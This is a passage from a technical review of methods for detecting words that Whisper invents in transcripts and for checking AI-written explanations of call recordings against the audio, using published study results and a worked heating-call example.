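Software can search a Whisper transcript for phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Barański and colleagues built a list of these from large-v3's transcripts of recordings without speech. They kept phrases that occurred more than four times and were unusual in English, with a log-probability below −10 under a separate model of the language. The list includes "Thanks for watching" (−13.32) but leaves out the most common invention, "Thank you" (−9.22), because deleting it everywhere would remove too much real speech.

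Their software first removes loops and then deletes any phrase on the list. On the spoken clips with added sounds, this reduced WER from 104.8% to 17.1%. Silero alone reduced it to 8.0%, and the two methods together reduced it to 6.5%. The researchers report that no invented text remained after they applied the list, but that result is circular because they counted only loops and phrases on the list as inventions.

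The method deletes a listed phrase even when somebody really says it. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" meets both of the researchers' criteria, since Whisper invented it hundreds of times, but a clinician interviewing someone about memory or depression would want to keep it. Barański and colleagues suggest an optional check called forced alignment, in which another model tries to match the phrase to the sound. If the match is poor, or if the speech sounds would have to be implausibly short or long, the phrase is probably invented.

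A phrase list is most useful on recordings already known to contain no speech. On real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in Zolkepli's collection. On clips from the same source that did contain speech, about a fifth of outputs also matched, and many of those may have been correct transcriptions.

Short lists catch few invented words. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a short list from 1,200 clips of everyday sounds, and it reduced the average rate of invented text only from 47.2% to 44.1%.

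### Detecting invented words in real speech

The methods so far mostly deal with noise and silence. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested whether software can detect invented text in transcripts of real speech. They used large-v3's transcripts of the annotated earnings calls in *HALAS*, and each detector had to decide whether a transcript contained any invented text.

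The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which combines two measures:

precision = correctly flagged transcripts ÷ all flagged transcripts

recall = correctly flagged transcripts ÷ all transcripts with invented text

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low unless most transcripts contain inventions.

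| Detector | Needs a correct transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three warning signs | No | 23.6% |
| Language model (Gemini 3 Flash) | No | 32.8% |
| Statistics of the text, such as characters per second | No | 37.7% |
| Language model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Yes | 58.7% |
| Whisper's internal values | No | 62.1% |
| Statistics of the text | Yes | 62.8% |
| Internal values and text statistics together | Yes | 68.3% |

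A working cascade has no correct transcript, so it can use only detectors that do not need one. The language model's fall from 58.7% to 32.8% is especially relevant because the language model in a cascade also lacks a correct transcript. The tested model did badly even though its instructions described typical Whisper inventions, so asking the model that scores the heating call to ignore invented words is unlikely to be enough.

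The best usable detector uses the decoder's internal values for the whole transcript. It found two thirds of the transcripts with invented text (66.7% recall), but about four in ten of its warnings were false (58.1% precision).

False warnings would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where invented text is rarer. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 8.6% of clean transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 clips contained invented text, it would find about 67 of them and wrongly flag around 850 others. The number of false warnings might be lower in practice because the *HALAS* clips are unusually difficult, but a company still could not safely delete every flagged passage.

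Together, the three main types of detector missed 12% of the transcripts with inventions. Almost all of the missed transcripts contained only a single added word, such as "was" or "the". Many such additions are harmless. But Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the inventions in *HALAS*, and it classified more than a quarter of those from large-v3 as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant.

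### Why silence is an easier test

The methods differ in what they need and in what they do to real speech:

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | A second, small model | Inventions during speech, and noise that resembles speech | Little harm to clear speech, but can delete whispers |
| Whisper's warning signs | Software that computes them | Inventions written with high confidence | Very few clips rejected at the default settings |
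| Steering with an autoencoder | Access to the encoder, and a trained autoencoder | About a quarter of non-speech clips | Some harm in English, severe harm in Chinese |
| Gated projection | Access to the decoder, and sample noise | A few per cent of non-speech clips | Rejects some clear speech |
| Fine-tuning on noise and spoken phrases | Training data and computing time | About half of the difficult recordings without a voice | Better on the phrases, worse in many languages |
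| Phrase list | A list for each language | New phrases and everyday words | Deletes listed phrases that people really say |
| Internal-state detector | Access to the decoder, and hand-marked examples | About a third of affected transcripts | None if it only flags text, but many false warnings |

The reported success rates don't give a reliable ranking because the researchers counted failures differently and used different settings. On the same 8,732 city sounds, their failure rates for unmodified large-v3 ranged from 76.08% to 99.97%.

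The correct transcript of a silent recording is empty, so a model can get a perfect score on silence by never writing anything. In the heating call, the software has to keep six words and remove the next four, which a test that accepts or rejects a whole window can't do. Researchers also ran the steered, projected and fine-tuned models on speech, but there they mainly measured WER, which shows how much damage a method does and not whether it removed invented words.

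In *HALAS*, all seven recognisers invented phrases such as "you", "okay", "good" and "question", which are normal in any business call. Jasiński and colleagues tried to detect inventions only by checking transcripts for familiar invented phrases, which worked barely better than chance.

Barański and colleagues' detector scored an F1 of 77.3% on speech with added sounds but only 56.1% on the natural speech in *HALAS*. Much of this gap arises because inventions were more common in the first set. The published figures imply that about 46% of it contained them, compared with only 15% of *HALAS*. If the shares were equal, the *HALAS* score would be about 69%, so natural speech still seems harder, but by less than the raw difference in scores.

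One remedy has reduced extra words within real speech, but in a different kind of recogniser. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a small language model writes the transcript from encoded audio. When the model invented a word, it was relying almost entirely on the text rather than the audio. Adding timing information and extra connections to the audio throughout the language model cut inserted words on clean audiobooks from 3.69% to 0.74% of the words spoken, though the share of words transcribed correctly also fell, from 94.58% to 94.16%. The result is promising, but insertions include small slips as well as invented phrases, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a whole invented sentence.

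## How can a finished explanation be checked against the recording?

The most reliable way to check an explanation is to split it into separate claims and listen to the part of the recording that each one refers to. Software can help by rejecting quotations that aren't in the transcript and picking out the passages that most need a human listener. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a cascade.

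### Searching the transcript for each quotation

Jiang and colleagues built an automatic check of this kind for their medical notes. In their main noise experiment, they only instructed the language model, Qwen, to support safety-critical claims with exact quotations. In a further test, they enforced the rule in three steps:

1. Qwen drafts the note and attaches a quotation to each field that matters for safety. It has the raw transcript to quote from and a cleaned-up version to reason from.
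2. Qwen then compares the draft with the raw transcript in a second role, in which it may only remove unsupported content.
3. An ordinary program searches the raw transcript for each quotation and discards any that does not match exactly. If a high-stakes field has no quotation left, the program blanks it.

They tested this on all 272 consultations at the highest noise level, where the speech was about three times as strong as the added sound (5 decibels):

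| Added sound | Measure | Original pipeline | With the quotation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | Unsafe notes | 40.4% | 33.5% |
| Room noise | Notes with a new false safety-critical warning | 66.2% | 51.8% |
| Other voices | Unsafe notes | 91.5% | 71.0% |
| Other voices | Notes with a new false safety-critical warning | 92.3% | 83.8% |

With room noise, the number of unsafe notes fell from 110 to 91, still more than twice the 37 that the original pipeline produced from clean recordings. The researchers introduced all three steps together, so the results don't show how much the search contributed. They also accept that the check makes notes less complete. A blank allergy field is better than a wrong one, but the check can also remove a real allergy, and they don't report how often that happened.

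The search can't detect words that the recogniser invented, such as "I take Metformin", because those words are in the transcript. It can also delete true information, because it finds no match when Whisper misspells a drug's name and the language model quotes the correct spelling.

In the heating call, the check is more useful against the claim that the customer's voice was warm than against the false thanks, because the transcript contains no description of the voice to quote. But the language model might quote "Thank you so much" as support for that claim, and the program would accept the quotation because it only checks that the words are in the transcript, not that they support the claim.

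### Real quotations that don't support the claim

The quotations that language models supply are often exact but not enough to support the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back up every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the wording, and another language model judged whether the quotations supported each claim. The sources were written documents, so the study tests whether the text supports the stated reason, but not whether speech recognition produced the right text.

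Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most quotations that did not fully support a claim supported part of it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation mentioned the aspirin and the dose but not the twelfth week.

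The figure is low mostly because the quotations were incomplete, not because the claims were invented. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had received, and it found full support for another 316 claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1%. But a reader who sees only a claim and its quotation can't tell whether a detail missing from the quotation came from the source or from the model.

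Conversations may make explanations harder to check, because speakers often divide a fact between them. If a clinician asks "Any allergies?" and the patient answers "Penicillin", neither utterance alone supports the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin. A check on a cascade has to confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript, that it supports the whole claim, and that somebody said it in the recording.

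### Checking one explanation claim by claim

Suppose the cascade explains its verdict on the heating call like this: "The customer is satisfied. The heating works again, the customer thanked the company, and the customer's voice was warm." The first sentence is the verdict, and the second contains three claims to check. The times in this table are invented:

| Claim | Quotation | Time | What a listener hears | Result |
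|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heating works again | "The heating works again" | 0:03–0:05 | Those words, after "um" and before "I suppose" | True, but the explanation omits the doubt |
| The customer thanked the company | "Thank you so much" | 0:06–0:08 | A sigh and somebody else's voice | False |
| The customer's voice was warm | None | Whole call | A flat voice | Uncheckable from text, and false on listening |

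Language models seem able to split text into claims. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models extract facts from consultations that the researchers had written themselves. The models recovered 646 of the 650 facts the researchers had listed. An explanation is much shorter than a consultation, but a claim in it can be hidden in a single adjective, as in "the grateful customer". Nobody seems to have tested how often models overlook such claims.

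The next step is to link each claim to a time span. Whisper supplies timestamps, and Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, describe a more detailed method. Whisper's attention heads spread their weight over short slices of the audio, and the method gives more influence to heads that concentrate on a few slices:

influence of a head = 1 − H ÷ log(number of slices)

H is the entropy of the head's weights, which measures how widely they are spread. In the formula's simplest setting, a head's influence ranges from 0, when its weight is spread evenly, to 1, when all its weight is on one slice. On audiobooks, the method located words about as well as the best competing method, and hiding the slices it selected reduced Whisper's confidence faster.

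That test used words whose position in the recording was known, but an invented word has no correct position. The method would still return a position, because it divides a fixed total weight among the slices. A reviewer can therefore use a time span to find where to listen, but not as proof that anybody spoke there.

A poor match between a transcript's words and the recording might reveal invented text, but the evidence for this is weak. Jasiński and colleagues tested how well alignment confidence, a measure of that match, detects transcripts with invented text. It had an AUROC of 0.608, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen transcript with invented text than to a randomly chosen one without it.

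The evidence for listening is better. In *HALAS*, two people independently checked each clip for invented text and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.87). Barański and colleagues had the annotators listen to each clip before reading the transcripts, then listen again. That order is sensible for any reviewer, because someone who has just read "Thank you so much" may be more likely to hear it in a mumble. Listening doesn't settle every case, though, and the person who resolved disagreements marked 14% of the examples as inaudible.

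### Using a second recogniser

A company with thousands of calls can't replay every quotation, so it might have software transcribe the relevant passages again. Using the same recogniser is risky because it may invent the same text twice. *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in long recordings, compares facts taken from transcripts with a fresh transcription of the original audio, made with the same recogniser and settings. This measures how consistent the process is, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't replace a human transcript. When Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews through Whisper twice, 125 of the 187 affected segments contained invented text both times. The wording usually changed, but a stock phrase might stay the same.

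A different recogniser can repeat an invention too, as all seven recognisers in *HALAS* did with "thank you". Barański and colleagues found that the ordinary versions of Whisper produced the most similar inventions, while Parakeet, an NVIDIA model, produced inventions least like the others. A recogniser from another family is therefore a better check on a Whisper transcript than another version of Whisper, though agreement on "thank you" would still be weak evidence that someone said it.

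Disagreement between recognisers does not prove that one of them invented text, either. The seven recognisers disagreed strongly on the clips in *HALAS*, yet Whisper large-v3 had invented text in only 23.8% of them. In most of the others, the recognisers presumably disagreed because they had misheard or missed words.

*Sommelier* (2026), a system for preparing speech data, combines three recognisers by voting. It accepts a word if at least two of them output it, and otherwise uses Whisper's version. That is reasonable for producing a complete transcript, but it can keep a word that only Whisper output. For checking an explanation, it would be better to have a person check such a word against the recording.

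Suppose a cascade cites 1,000 quotations, 20 of which Whisper invented. A second recogniser repeats four of the inventions and fails to confirm the other 16, along with 98 of the 980 real quotations. A reviewer who listens to ten seconds of audio for each of these 114 unconfirmed quotations finds 16 inventions and misses four. This takes 19 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 47 minutes for all 1,000. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody seems to have measured how well a second recogniser confirms the quotations in a cascade's explanations.

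The length of the replayed passage also matters, because Whisper hallucinated text more often in one-second clips without speech than in ten-second ones. Including a few seconds on either side of the quotation may reduce these errors and also gives a human listener context.

A second transcript cannot confirm that a voice was warm. Software could look for words such as "tone", "sounded" and "sighed" and mark claims that use them as uncheckable from text, but this step also appears to be untested. Some cases would need judgement, because "the customer sounded relieved" may describe the voice or only summarise the words, and a claim about a long pause can be checked if the transcript includes timestamps.

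### Changing the recording

Someone who listens to the recording can check whether a claim about it is true, but not whether the system based the claim on the sound. To test that, researchers change the recording and run the system again. If a model cites a barking dog to justify its answer, the justification should change when the bark is removed.

Mousavi and colleagues replaced sounds with silence or noise, and Audio Flamingo 3 often still described the missing sounds. When they mixed in a voice that repeatedly stated a wrong answer, the model's accuracy on questions about animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%, which suggests that it relied more on the spoken words than on the animal sounds.

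A changed explanation is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. *When Silence Matters* (2025) reports that when direct-audio models were given text problems with irrelevant audio, silence disrupted the results about as much as synthetic noise. If an explanation changes after someone mutes a recording, the silence may have disturbed the model. A good test therefore also needs changes to the recording that should not affect the explanation.

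Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of edit in *TRACE*. They assembled ten-second scenes from recorded sounds and asked five direct-audio models yes-or-no questions, such as whether one sound came before another. Some edits changed the correct answer, for example by removing a sound or swapping two sounds, while others, such as a different background, left it the same.

When the correct answer changed, Qwen3-Omni, the most responsive model, changed its answer correctly only 45.9% of the time, and Audio Flamingo Next, the least responsive, did so 22.8% of the time. When the correct answer stayed the same, models changed their answers in 9.3% to 20.1% of cases. Running only one of these tests could easily mislead a company, because a model that answers at random can look responsive on the first, and a model that always gives the same answer looks stable on the second.

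Morais and colleagues also measured which parts of a recording affected each answer. They muted half-second slices in many combinations and recorded how the model's preference for "yes" or "no" changed. They then compared the effect of the relevant sound with its length:

concentration = share of the total effect that comes from the relevant sound ÷ share of the clip that the sound occupies

If a bark lasts two seconds of a ten-second clip and accounts for 30% of the effect, the concentration is 0.30 ÷ 0.20, or 1.5. The researchers called an answer grounded if this number was above 1, which is a lenient threshold.

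Between 66.6% and 72.5% of the wrong answers were grounded in this sense. The rate across all answers was 69.1% to 73.1%, so whether a model had used the relevant sound was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. An explanation can likewise refer to the right moment in a recording and misinterpret it. The study used artificial scenes without speech and did not examine written explanations, so it doesn't show how often this happens when a model explains a judgment about a voice.

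Similar tests would be simple to run on a cascade, but none seem to have been published. A researcher could mute the end of the heating call and run both models again. If "Thank you so much" still appeared, it could not have come from speech at that point. If the phrase disappeared, that would not prove the customer had said it, because small changes in the sound can also change what Whisper hallucinates.

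### Explanations designed to be checked

Developers can also make a system give its reasons in a form that software can test. *VeriSpoof*, the direct-audio model that detects faked speech, writes its explanation as a series of statements in fixed fields. During testing, software checks each type of statement without relying on the model:

| Statement | Example | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
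| Observation | The loudness of the speech | Measures the recording |
| Recording condition | Whether the recording contains added noise | Looks up which effects the researchers applied |
| Location of the fake | The seconds that contain synthetic speech | Compares them with labelled times |
| Source | The kind of generator that made the speech | Looks up the generator |

Only the first check would normally be possible for a recording from outside the laboratory, because nobody would have the labels. Where labels were available, they showed that the stated times were often imprecise. The researchers divided the length of the overlap between the stated and true spans by the total time the two spans covered. If the stated span runs from 2 to 3 seconds and the true span from 2.5 to 3.5, the result is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. The average was about 0.6 on recordings with one or a few edits, but only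 0.25 and 0.31 on two collections with many short edits.

The developers also tested whether the verdict depended on the stated evidence. They replaced the stated location with its opposite, for example by changing a span of synthetic speech to "none", and had the model decide again. The verdict followed the altered evidence in 99.5% of cases when the wording was not seen in training. Without special training on reversed evidence, the figure was 73.8%. The verdict never changed when the developers contradicted statements that should not affect it, such as those about recording conditions.

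This shows that the explanation affected the verdict, but not that it was true. A model trained this way will also follow a false statement about the location. The rule it learned is also unusually simple, since a recording counts as fake if any part of it is synthetic. No comparable rule connects a customer's words and tone to satisfaction. A cascade could still put quoted words, times and measured properties such as pause length in separate fields, and have no field for the warmth of a voice.

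### Detecting a fabrication before the model answers

Another approach is to predict from a model's internal values whether it is about to make something up. Nesterenko and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-Audio in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, using the 235 questions that the human recordings did not answer. They trained a probe, a small statistical model, to predict which of these questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway. The probe used Qwen2-Audio's internal values from after it had processed the recording and the question but before it wrote a word.

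The best version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.773, so it gave the higher risk score to the right question in about 77% of pairs.

The researchers compared this with a common method that needs no access to the model's internal values. They had Qwen2-Audio answer each question ten times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied, assuming that an uncertain model gives varied answers. This method's AUROC was 0.506, no better than guessing. For 92% of the questions, all ten answers received the same verdict, and the researchers conclude that the model was confidently repeating the same fabrication. The 92% figure alone is slightly weaker evidence for this, because a verdict records only whether an answer was wrong, so ten different fabrications would also receive the same verdict.

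The probe's score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.671 to 0.863, because Qwen2-Audio answered all but 25 of the 235 questions wrongly. The researchers also tried sixteen versions of the probe and reported the best, although several others scored between 0.73 and 0.77.

The experiment tested both methods only on the direct-audio model, not on the cascade. The probe might also work on a cascade's language model, because it adapts a method developed for text-only models and worked best on internal values from the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the question. Values at the audio positions were of little use. But such a probe could at best detect that the transcript lacks an answer, so it would miss an answer that Whisper had invented. The experiment also concerned answers, and a false reason for a correct answer may produce different internal values.

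### What reviewers miss without the audio

Companies often use a language model as a judge to compare a finished document with the transcript. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a judge on pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

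Judges found more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

An explanation of the heating call has the same weakness. A judge would find "the heating works again" in the transcript and might not notice that the explanation left out "I suppose". Listing the customer's statements first could reveal this omission, but not the missing sigh, pause or "um", because the transcript doesn't contain them.

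The good results on added statements don't apply to words that Whisper invented, because a judge that works correctly will find those words in the transcript and accept them. The earlier audit by Fox and colleagues has the same limitation.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and other mistakes at similar rates. Nobody appears to have measured how often people reading only the transcript notice words that the recogniser added. This is probably difficult, because many of the added words are ordinary. Jasiński and colleagues consider single added words such as "was" impossible to identify without the audio.

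A transcript written by a person is better for checking, but it can be wrong too. The annotators of *HALAS* often found mistakes in the human transcripts that came with the earnings calls, and could correct them only because they had the recordings. Nobody can make such corrections if the supplier deletes the audio, as Nabla did.
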